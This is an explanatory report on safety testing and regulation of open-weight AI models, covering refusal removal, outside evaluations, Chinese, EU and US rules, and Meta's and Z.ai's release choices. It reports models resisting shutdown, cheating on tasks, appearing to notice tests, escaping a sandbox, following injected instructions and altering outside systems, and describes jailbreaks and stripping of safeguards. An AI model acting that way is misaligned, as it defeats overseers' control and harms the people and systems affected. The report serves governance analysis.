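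Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 as released, then again after weakening its refusals. The released model produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). After the tampering, the model's refusal rates on two standard sets of harmful requests fell to about 3% and 2%, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Its scientific ability stayed about the same, and its scores on some cyber tests fell by only a few percent.

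Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has campaigned on the dangers of open weights, so it stood to benefit from an alarming result. But anyone who doubts the figures can download the model and repeat the test, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Mythos Preview's weights.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, studied loss of control. In October 2026 it ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public service, without funding from the company. When the model was warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2%. Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several respects, but warned that it often seemed to recognise that it was being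 tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

Gray Swan's public tracker uses 17 benchmarks and mostly measures how models behave as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. One benchmark hides malicious instructions in text that the model processes. Within 15 attacks, NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL followed such instructions 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon, iAfrica reports. But closed models can also behave badly. On a benchmark for cheating at assigned tasks, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These results are useful to a business choosing a model, but they provide little evidence about whether an open model could help somebody build a weapon.

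### Can outsiders do the developer's testing?

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the tampering evaluation that the developer skipped, whereas only the developer and testers it trusts can run one on a closed model.

Outside results can't stop a release if they appear after the weights are out. The table shows how long after release some of them appeared. The date for GLM-5.3 assumes that Z.ai kept to the two-week delay it announced on 14 August.

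| Model | Weights public | Outside testers | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI | 8 July, about three weeks later |
| Kimi K3 | Planned by 27 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July, four days before the planned date |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August 2026 | CAISI, then Anthropic | 17 and 29 September, about three and five weeks later |

Late results still have some value. Companies can avoid an unsafe model or add their own safeguards, security teams can learn which attacks to expect, and developers can use the findings to plan their next model. But if CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 gave decisive help with a biological attack, Z.ai could not have recalled the copies already downloaded over the previous three weeks.

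Kimi K3 is the most encouraging case, because Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July, before the planned release of the weights. This gave UK AISI and CAISI a week to produce the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In their tests, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on the simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the strongest models achieved on about half the tasks.

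The test was also limited. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only selected cyber tests, and they based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They also could not modify the weights because they did not have them. A developer can test a near-final version for months with full access, as OpenAI did, and it knows what went into the training data.

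Even after release, testers often leave the safeguards in place. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights but did not test a version with the refusals removed, and it describes its misuse results as a lower bound. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance and says it probably underestimated them slightly. So developers can't assume that outside testers will find the worst case.

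### The marginal-risk argument

A developer might reply that its model doesn't need such elaborate testing because stronger models are already available. On this view, the relevant measure is marginal risk, or how much the release adds to what an attacker could already do, and a weaker model adds little.

The argument has merit, and OpenAI used it for gpt-oss. OpenAI put more emphasis than in earlier releases on how the model differed from existing ones, because it could do so little after publishing the weights. The argument also seems reasonable for a company such as Mistral, whose Large 4 trailed some Chinese open models in independent tests. The world may learn little from a thorough biological evaluation of Large 4 if attackers would choose a Chinese model instead.

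How much K3 adds to attackers' capabilities depends on how well closed labs prevent misuse of their own models. On the simulated network, the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, but UK AISI and CAISI had tested closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. K3's 17 steps would add nothing if attackers could use those models freely. If the safeguards worked perfectly, attackers would be left with GLM-5.2, which reached step 11, and K3 would add six steps.

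Closed models can be jailbroken too. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, The Next Web reports. But a closed lab can fix a jailbreak or ban a user, so an attacker can't rely on continued access. The strongest open model gives attackers abilities that no other unrestricted model offers, however far ahead the closed labs are. Being a few months behind those labs is therefore a poor excuse for not testing it for dangerous capabilities.

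Small increases in capability can also accumulate across releases. If every developer releases a model only when it scores at most three points above the best open model, ten releases in a row could still raise the best available score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that developers should also consider absolute risk, meaning what a model can do regardless of what other models can do.

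Absolute risk matters because some harms don't require the best model. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that the open models it tested on intelligence and weapons tasks were behind the frontier but often capable enough to cause concern. Anthropic has a commercial interest here too, but the point doesn't depend on its figures. If an attack becomes feasible at a certain level of ability, an open model that reaches that level four months after frontier models still makes the attack feasible.

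Supporters of openness would add that releasing a model also helps people defend against attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend against a breach by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Both could be right about different victims. The argument that release helps defenders is also stronger for cybersecurity, where they can use the model to find and fix flaws, than for biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to make than a software patch.

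Even if the marginal-risk argument is sound, it can't justify skipping tests altogether, since a developer has to measure its model to know that it is behind the frontier. General benchmarks might be enough for a model that is far behind, but they are less reliable for one near the frontier. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability, but to one from February 2026 in cyber ability. GLM-5.3's developer was surprised by how quickly cyber ability grew.

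### Why a separable practice did not spread

Running an existing test costs little. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network cost $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, so ten attempts would cost $460 and about $12. The 70 short tasks, with five attempts each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, could use at most 875 million tokens, or roughly $400 for GLM-5.2 at the same average price per token. Removing a model's refusals costs more, but Anthropic used only about 2,200 hours of chip time, worth about $4,400, to remove them from GLM-5.3.

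These figures cover computing but not the people needed to design the tasks, recruit the experts and read the transcripts to see whether the model cheated. OpenAI's threat model assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars of computing, and a developer that wanted to simulate this attacker fully might have to spend a similar amount. Cost is therefore a plausible reason for developers to avoid expert baselines and serious tampering tests.

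Cost is a poor reason to avoid automated evaluations. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it published coding results and claimed that it was the strongest open model on standard coding tests. CAISI found no results from the company on cyber benchmarks, agent security or safeguards. Adding a public set of hacking challenges to the coding tests would have cost little and wouldn't have restricted anyone who downloaded the model, so openness can't explain the omission either.

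A more likely reason is that customers weren't asking for the results. Guard models and refusals help a company sell a hosted product, but a report that a model can't help with a pathogen attracts few customers. Security firms, however, do want models with cyber ability. The GLM-5.3 model card lists it as an improvement alongside coding, and Z.ai published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. If customer interest is the reason, open-weight developers are likely to publish cyber scores well before biological ones.

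A rival explanation is that developers avoid evaluations because a bad result could force them to withhold a model. If so, they should test more openly once they can delay the release instead. Z.ai's two releases fit this explanation well. The company reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3, it published scores and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks of testing, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported at the time. But GLM-5.3 also had better scores to advertise, and CAISI had criticised its predecessor's safeguards in July. Either could explain the change just as well.

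OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss is evidence against the explanation that developers avoid testing mainly because they fear being bound by the results. OpenAI had a written framework with thresholds, so a bad result could have caused it real difficulty. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no published framework as of December 2025, so no public rule obliged them to hold anything back. If fear of being bound were the main obstacle, they should have been more willing to test than OpenAI was.

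OpenAI had less to lose than DeepSeek, however. It earns its money mainly from closed models and could have shelved gpt-oss without much damage to its business. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so an alarming result would affect the product its reputation depends on. A fairer test of the explanation is therefore a company that publishes its best models and finds something worrying in one of them. Z.ai was in that position with GLM-5.3, and it published the weights after two weeks.

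## What laws and public criticism have demanded

Regulatory pressure is easier to test than the other explanations because China, the European Union and the United States have asked different things of developers at different times. If developers mainly do what the law requires, filters should be most common where regulators target harmful output, and dangerous-capability evaluations should appear where regulators ask for them. This comparison is rough because companies in the three places also differ in funding, computing power and customers.

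The table lists the main rules. Some use a threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs during training, as a rough proxy for capability.

| Rule | Date | Whom it covers | Main content | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures on generative AI services | In force August 2023 | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Keep prohibited content out of the service | Covers hosted open models, but not publishing weights alone |
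| China: national standard on generative AI services | In force November 2025 | The same companies | Filter inputs and training data; test outputs and refusals | Same as above |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Published September 2026 | Nobody is legally bound | Guidance on risks, including loss of control | Lists removable safeguards as a risk |
| EU: AI Act rules on general-purpose models | In force August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Developers offering such models in the EU | Documentation and copyright; evaluation and risk reduction for the most capable models | Partial exemption, but not for the most capable models |
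| US: federal pre-release review | Summer 2026 | Companies that volunteer | Government review before release | Apparently excluded |
| California: SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Large developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Publish a safety framework and risk reports | No exemption |

### China regulates the service

China's Interim Measures make companies responsible for what their public AI services produce. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures apply to both open and closed models, but deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and user rights. They deal less with testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

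*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, gives the practical details. Providers must use keyword lists, classification models and other means to check what users type, and take measures such as suspending users who repeatedly enter prohibited material. The standard's reference method calls for at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. It also calls for at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and another 500 legitimate questions that it should answer, including ones about China's history and political system.

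The standard also requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. A filter can't meet this requirement, because the standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any other processing. A provider therefore has to make the model itself safer, and the standard suggests safety fine-tuning as one way. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a rule written for hosted services can also affect what downloaders get. Without its filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of DeepSeek's ordinary test questions. This doesn't show that R1 would have failed the standard, because DeepSeek used different questions and released R1 before the standard took effect.

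Providers must also filter all their training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Yet Casper and colleagues found no mention of safety-related data curation for DeepSeek-R1 or GLM-4.5. Both models came out before the standard took effect, but Chinese standard-setters had published the technical document it was based on in February 2024. Some Chinese developers may therefore filter their data to comply without describing it in a technical report.

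None of the 31 risks concerns a model's ability to help somebody make a biological weapon. The closest are promoting terrorism and endangering national security. A company could remove every document that promotes terrorism and leave every virology textbook in place, so compliance with this rule is weak evidence that a company has done the kind of filtering that *Deep Ignorance* tested.

Companies may also have influenced the regulators. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard, so some of its requirements may describe what the two companies already did. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the text, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry.

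### Chinese guidance on severe risks

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, released a broader document on 14 September 2026. That document, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of test environments and attacked real systems. It says people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of open models, and developers can't fix every copy with a central update. It also criticises closed models for having safety rules that outsiders can't easily inspect.

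The framework's previous edition, from September 2025, was already partly a response to the worldwide spread of open models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The framework is guidance, and no law obliges developers to follow it. But Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A developer might therefore follow it to stay on good terms with the authorities.

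China's rules on AI agents are closer to becoming binding. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a policy issued in May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Chinese authorities have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. These measures could lead to more testing for loss of control, but they don't address biological weapons.

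China's leaders have meanwhile encouraged open releases. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China. Soon afterwards, a state broadcaster's social media account took a more cautious line in an article that HK01 republished as *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見*. The article defended Chinese open models against American criticism but relayed a proposal that developers assess dangerous capabilities before release. Companies could reasonably have concluded that the government wanted them to keep publishing weights and to take more care over the strongest models.

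### China's proposed export licences

In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed a rule that does depend on capability. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model used at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or was at a "global leading" level. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to meet the compute threshold, but four met the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3 and two Qwen models.

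A model would be at a global leading level if it ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as overall performance, usage, training efficiency or safety performance. A developer could therefore, in principle, need a licence because its model ranked highly on safety.

ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as protection for intellectual property. The controls would give the state a say over some releases, but a licence requirement based on size or ranking doesn't test whether a model can help with an attack. The draft might even encourage companies to publish large models before the rule becomes final, because it excludes technology that is already public.

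The effect on open releases is still uncertain. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) reports that the ministries plan automatic licences for open-source releases. A temporary duty to register exports already applies, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes its scope as unsettled. The catalogue changes were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), so they can't explain what developers did in 2025.

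### The EU exempts some open models

The EU's AI Act exempts developers from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Developers of those models have to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find, whether or not they publish the weights.

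ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's. At that level SB 53 doesn't apply, but EU law gives regulators a basis for requiring evaluations if the developers offer the models in Europe.

The exemption also depends on the type of licence. DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the permissive MIT licence, which should qualify if the model poses no systemic risk. Mistral Medium 3.5 probably wouldn't qualify, because its licence has a revenue carve-out.

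Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document completed in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. The third draft already limited its safety chapter to models with systemic risk (Digital Watch, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). METR (2025) turned the final version of that chapter into a template for company policies, with headings for identifying risks, deciding which are acceptable and checking whether safeguards work. METR's earlier template, based on the third draft, also included safety margins and independent external assessors.

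The Code comes closer than the other rules to requiring tamper resistance. Signatories must make their safeguards robust enough against adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and account for how they release the model. But the Code doesn't prescribe tamper-resistant training. It lists data filtering, refusal training and staged access among the possible measures, so signatories have several other ways to comply.

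Mistral signed the Code and Meta declined, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Comparing these two open-weight developers has produced little evidence so far. Mistral was still missing from Bengio and colleagues' list of companies with safety frameworks in November 2025. It released Shieldstral in August 2026, the month the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Mistral presented the guard as a product for customers who want to apply their own policies, not as a response to the Code, although the timing suggests a possible link.

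Mistral may have done more than it has made public. Signatories to the EU's code of practice report to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the AI Act. If the EU rules are working, the first evidence may be in confidential reports, which audits of public disclosures would miss.

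### The United States reviews mostly closed models

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) says the programme is secretive but apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and the Little Tech Association, an industry group, against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He considers the review voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse it risk export controls or other intervention.

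The exclusion could have an odd result for Meta's models. During cybersecurity testing, a testing company's mistake gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another firm's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the exclusion works as MacCarthy describes, Muse Spark 1.2 would escape a review that applies to 1.1, even though Meta can withdraw a closed model but can't recall published weights.

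A common argument for the exclusion is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because an attacker will remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning. This reply is weak because a closed lab can withdraw fine-tuning access and ban the user. A better reply is that a reviewer can test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

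California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, as TensorFeed notes, and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework, and it has written a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the commitments that the law can enforce. The older framework still goes beyond those commitments, so the law made only part of OpenAI's existing practice enforceable. New York's comparable law, the RAISE Act, doesn't take effect until January 2027, too late to have shaped the releases discussed here.

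### Did practice follow the rules?

Chinese content rules are a good explanation for the spread of filters in China. DeepSeek runs its filter on its hosted service, which the rules cover, but doesn't include it with its downloadable models, which are outside the rules. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which most foreign developers of guard models have little reason to include.

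But guard models also spread where no law required them. Meta published Llama Guard in 2023, and IBM, NVIDIA and Google followed with their own, although the United States had no enforceable rules for open-weight models as late as July 2025. American companies must have had other reasons, most obviously business customers who don't want an offensive chatbot. Chinese companies have such customers too, so Chinese law probably explains what their filters look for better than why the filters exist.

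Evaluations are a better test of the pressure explanation. China had no binding rule requiring tests for dangerous capabilities and, as the explanation predicts, SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had published a full set for a frontier text model. OpenAI is the obvious counterexample, because it published its tampering evaluation of gpt-oss in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce the AI Act and months before SB 53 took effect. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI's example alone evidently didn't put enough pressure on them to follow.

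The EU should eventually provide the best evidence on whether pressure explains which safeguards developers adopt, because it requires evaluations of the most capable open models and can now punish developers that skip them. If Mistral, Meta and the Chinese companies begin to report such tests in Europe but not elsewhere, pressure will look like a strong explanation. Enforcement began only a few months ago, so it is too early to tell.

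For tamper-resistant training, the comparison can't separate the explanations at all. No regime specifically requires it and no developer in the audit reported it, so we can't see in any country how a legal requirement affects adoption. Even if a law required it, developers might not comply, because TAR and similar methods don't yet work well enough.

### Criticism of harmful answers

Critics can pressure a company where regulators don't, and they tend to start with failures anyone can see, such as a model answering a request it should have refused. In July 2026, the security firm Mindgard found that it could jailbreak Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. The models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations and offered recommendations of their own, Mint reports. Mindgard also warned that hackers might be able to use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on connected computers.

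Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review, was talking to Mindgard, and welcomed outside testing. Mindgard hadn't established whether the information about weapons would work. Moonshot could therefore answer the criticism by making the models refuse more reliably, without finding out how much they know about biology.

DeepSeek faced similar criticism in early 2025. Soon after R1's release, researchers at Cisco reported that the model had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, its safety appendix included DeepSeek's own HarmBench results with and without the filter. *Scientific American* reported that the team had added details about safety in response to the journal's reviewers. Peer review therefore improved what DeepSeek disclosed, though months after the release. We don't know whether the earlier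 criticism led DeepSeek to strengthen the filter, since the company may have had it from the start.

Both episodes support the idea that reputational pressure favours filters and refusals. The critics measured harmful answers, and these safeguards reduce them quickly. Spending the same money on an expert biology evaluation would not have helped a company respond to a journalist with a screenshot of a harmful answer.

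### Criticism of what filters can't fix

Some newer criticism concerns the removal of safeguards. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about ricin that the original had refused. The creator of the software it used said that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

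This is the kind of bad publicity that should push developers to release tamper-resistant models, if publicity were enough. As far as is publicly known, neither Meta nor Google has released one in response. The immaturity of the methods explains this better than indifference does.

In October 2026, Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data while preserving general coding skills, according to Mehr News' *قابلیتهای سایبری هوش مصنوعی چینی محدود شد* (2026), which cites Reuters. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so this change would also affect the model people download. The company said it didn't want the weights to extend the frontier of cyber capability. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities.

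These changes followed a summer of attention to cyber risks. British and American government testers had published K3's results on simulated attacks, and researchers said in August that the model had got around the UK institute's test sandbox. On 1 September, a senior Chinese regulator called for particular vigilance about models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. Moonshot then acted on cyber data, whereas Mindgard's findings about biological weapons had, as far as is known, led only to a review. Moonshot seems to have been responding to the risk that officials were discussing, although it may have been worried about what its own model could do.

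DeepSeek's change of policy is the strongest case that pressure can produce testing. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of how it will manage severe risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers. DeepSeek will decide on hosted access and the release of weights separately. It also plans to test models intended for download with the hosted service's protections switched off, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

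About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. DeepSeek's plan to test without guardrails addresses this difference. But DeepSeek is unlikely to have written its policy in a week, and Concordia's report was the latest of several criticisms. SemiAnalysis had published its count of missing safety results in October, and TC260 had released its framework in September. Actualno calls DeepSeek's policy a direct consequence of the change in Chinese attitudes that the framework represents, but doesn't quote the company saying so.

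No law examined here obliged DeepSeek to adopt the policy, and the company kept considerable discretion. It says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. A model at or beyond the frontier in one of the four areas may still qualify for release if DeepSeek's own analysis documents a sufficient safety margin. Outsiders can check that analysis only if DeepSeek publishes the tests behind it.

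## Release decisions and competition with closed labs

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy allows the company to host a model without publishing its weights. Meta had begun doing this in April, after years of publishing the weights of its Llama models. Such decisions help to test two of the explanations. If competition with closed labs determines which safeguards developers adopt, their testing should change when they change how they earn money from a model. If developers instead choose safeguards for their compatibility with openness, they should accept evaluations, which don't restrict users, and object only to safeguards that restrict them.

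### Meta closes its best model and publishes its tests

Meta has published guard models since 2023, and it needs such tools for its own products. According to its April 2026 safety policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta uses LlamaFirewall, an open-source program that looks for malicious instructions hidden in text, as one layer of defence on models it deploys. Once Meta has built such a tool for itself, sharing it takes little extra work.

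Meta did much less to publish evaluations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that, under its previous policy, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it couldn't reduce the risk. That promise did not cover a model that only matched what a rival already offered. Even so, *Beyond the Binary* noted in July 2025 that Meta had published no assessment of its most advanced open models against the policy.

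On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, its first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. The same day, Meta announced its new safety policy and a report on the model's risks in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable for a model that people use through Meta's own assistant.

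So Meta's published testing improved when it released a closed model, as the competition explanation predicts. But California's SB 53 had also taken effect in January, and Muse Spark was far more capable than its predecessors. It scored 52 on an index compiled by the testing service Artificial Analysis, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's best open model a year earlier. A company may need to test a model near the frontier more thoroughly whether or not it releases the weights.

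The test results don't seem to have been the main reason for keeping the weights private. Meta gave Muse Spark its lowest risk rating, "moderate or lower", for both cyber and loss of control, so its policy didn't require it to withhold the weights on those grounds. The Decoder points to Meta's need to start recouping its enormous spending on AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta also claimed to have matched Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Publishing the weights would have shown rivals some of the design.

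In October, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology because of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. By then Meta had also launched Muse Wonder, a stronger closed model, without publishing performance data. Meta had released its best models openly while they trailed the closed labs' models, then kept its best model closed once it had caught up. That is hard to explain if Meta was committed to openness on principle and chose which safeguards to accept on that basis.

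### What Meta promised for open models, and what it did

Meta's 2026 policy is stricter about open weights than the old one. Meta now rates a model as high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to an attack, whereas before the model had to be the only one that could help. Before publishing weights, Meta promises to train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate its maximum capability, and to consider attackers who can retrain it. If Meta publishes the weights of a model it first released as closed, it promises to update the risk report.

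These commitments amount to a tampering evaluation, which Casper and colleagues had found at only one developer in ten. Meta also weakened one part of its policy, which no longer explicitly commits Meta to stop developing a critical-risk model and instead allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

A high risk rating has very different consequences for closed and open models. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) reported that the company could not rule out high chemical and biological risk or high cybersecurity risk before it added protections. Meta added several layers of protections, judged that the remaining risk was moderate or lower, and released the model as a hosted service. If Meta had wanted to publish the weights, its policy would have called for protections that hold up against an attacker who retrains the model, which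 nobody has yet shown how to build reliably.

The next open release, Muse Glimmer, avoided this problem because the promises about open frontier models didn't apply to it. The model, released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters and runs on a well-equipped home computer. According to Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, it "does not fall under the definition" of frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark.

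Meta tested the model anyway, but only partly. It ran six chemistry and biology benchmarks and further tests on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers, and rated the risk moderate or lower. For cyber and loss-of-control risks, it ran no separate assessments for the rating and inferred the results from Muse Spark's. The model card does not describe any attempt to fine-tune the model for harm, though it refers readers to a longer report.

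| Test | Muse Glimmer (30B) | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.6 (27B) | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| VCT (virology) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Meta argues from these figures that Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats, since it scores about as well as other models its size and below larger open ones. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it doesn't account for how easy each model is to run. Kimi K3 has at least two trillion parameters and needs expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues point out that this hardware requirement concentrates the risk from the largest open models among well-resourced attackers. Glimmer scores within two points of K3 on laboratory protocols but runs on a single graphics card.

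Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Arab 48 reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and derives from Muse Spark 1.2, with additional safety training for use outside Meta's own controls. Meta intended that training to make the model harder to misuse when people run it without guardrails, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*. Neither article explains whether the training survives fine-tuning, which matters more than whether an unmodified copy refuses harmful requests.

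If version 1.2 was at least as capable as 1.1, Meta's policy left it few ways to publish the weights. It could have shown with new tests that the risk was moderate after all, removed the dangerous abilities, or demonstrated that its safety training withstands retraining. The last would be a breakthrough, because earlier methods did badly in independent tests. Outsiders should expect to learn which option Meta took from the updated report it promised for such cases.

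Meta's sequence of releases gives some support to the competition explanation. Commercial considerations also seem to have brought Meta back to open weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the return to rising running costs and to businesses that want control over their models. But Meta also assessed Glimmer, an open model, although its policy didn't require this, and it has now committed in writing to test open frontier models as harshly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

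### Z.ai's delay and Z.ai's advice

Z.ai earns money from hosted models but also gives away the weights of its strongest ones, so it resembles DeepSeek more than Meta. When it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it had not published a safety framework. SaferAI then reported that the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given.

Tse and colleagues describe a staged release for GLM-5.3, in a framework that three Z.ai employees helped to write. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, broader access and an API followed, and Z.ai published the weights once its evaluations and preparations were complete. The source for this account is a statement that Z.ai posted on 14 August, about two weeks before the weights were due. A statement made that early can show what Z.ai planned, but not what its partners found or whether a bad result would have stopped the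 release.

The delay may also have cost Z.ai less than it appears. Under the plan, paying customers could use the hosted model before anyone could download it. Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3 in July, selling access for about eleven days before the planned release of the weights. During such a period, no other company can compete by hosting the same model. Staged release can therefore serve a developer's commercial interests as well as safety, and two cases are too few to show which motive mattered more.

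The framework followed in November 2026. It calls for much more testing than Z.ai has described for GLM-5.3, as the table shows.

| Tse and colleagues' advice for open models near the frontier | What Z.ai has described for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Give outside testers access before publishing the weights | Early access for vetted security partners |
| Attack the model through fine-tuning and other changes to see the worst it can do | No such test in the framework's account of the release |
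| Give auditors the weights and internal states | "Controlled settings", with no mention of access to weights |
| Publish evaluation data with the weights | Scores on two cyber benchmarks |

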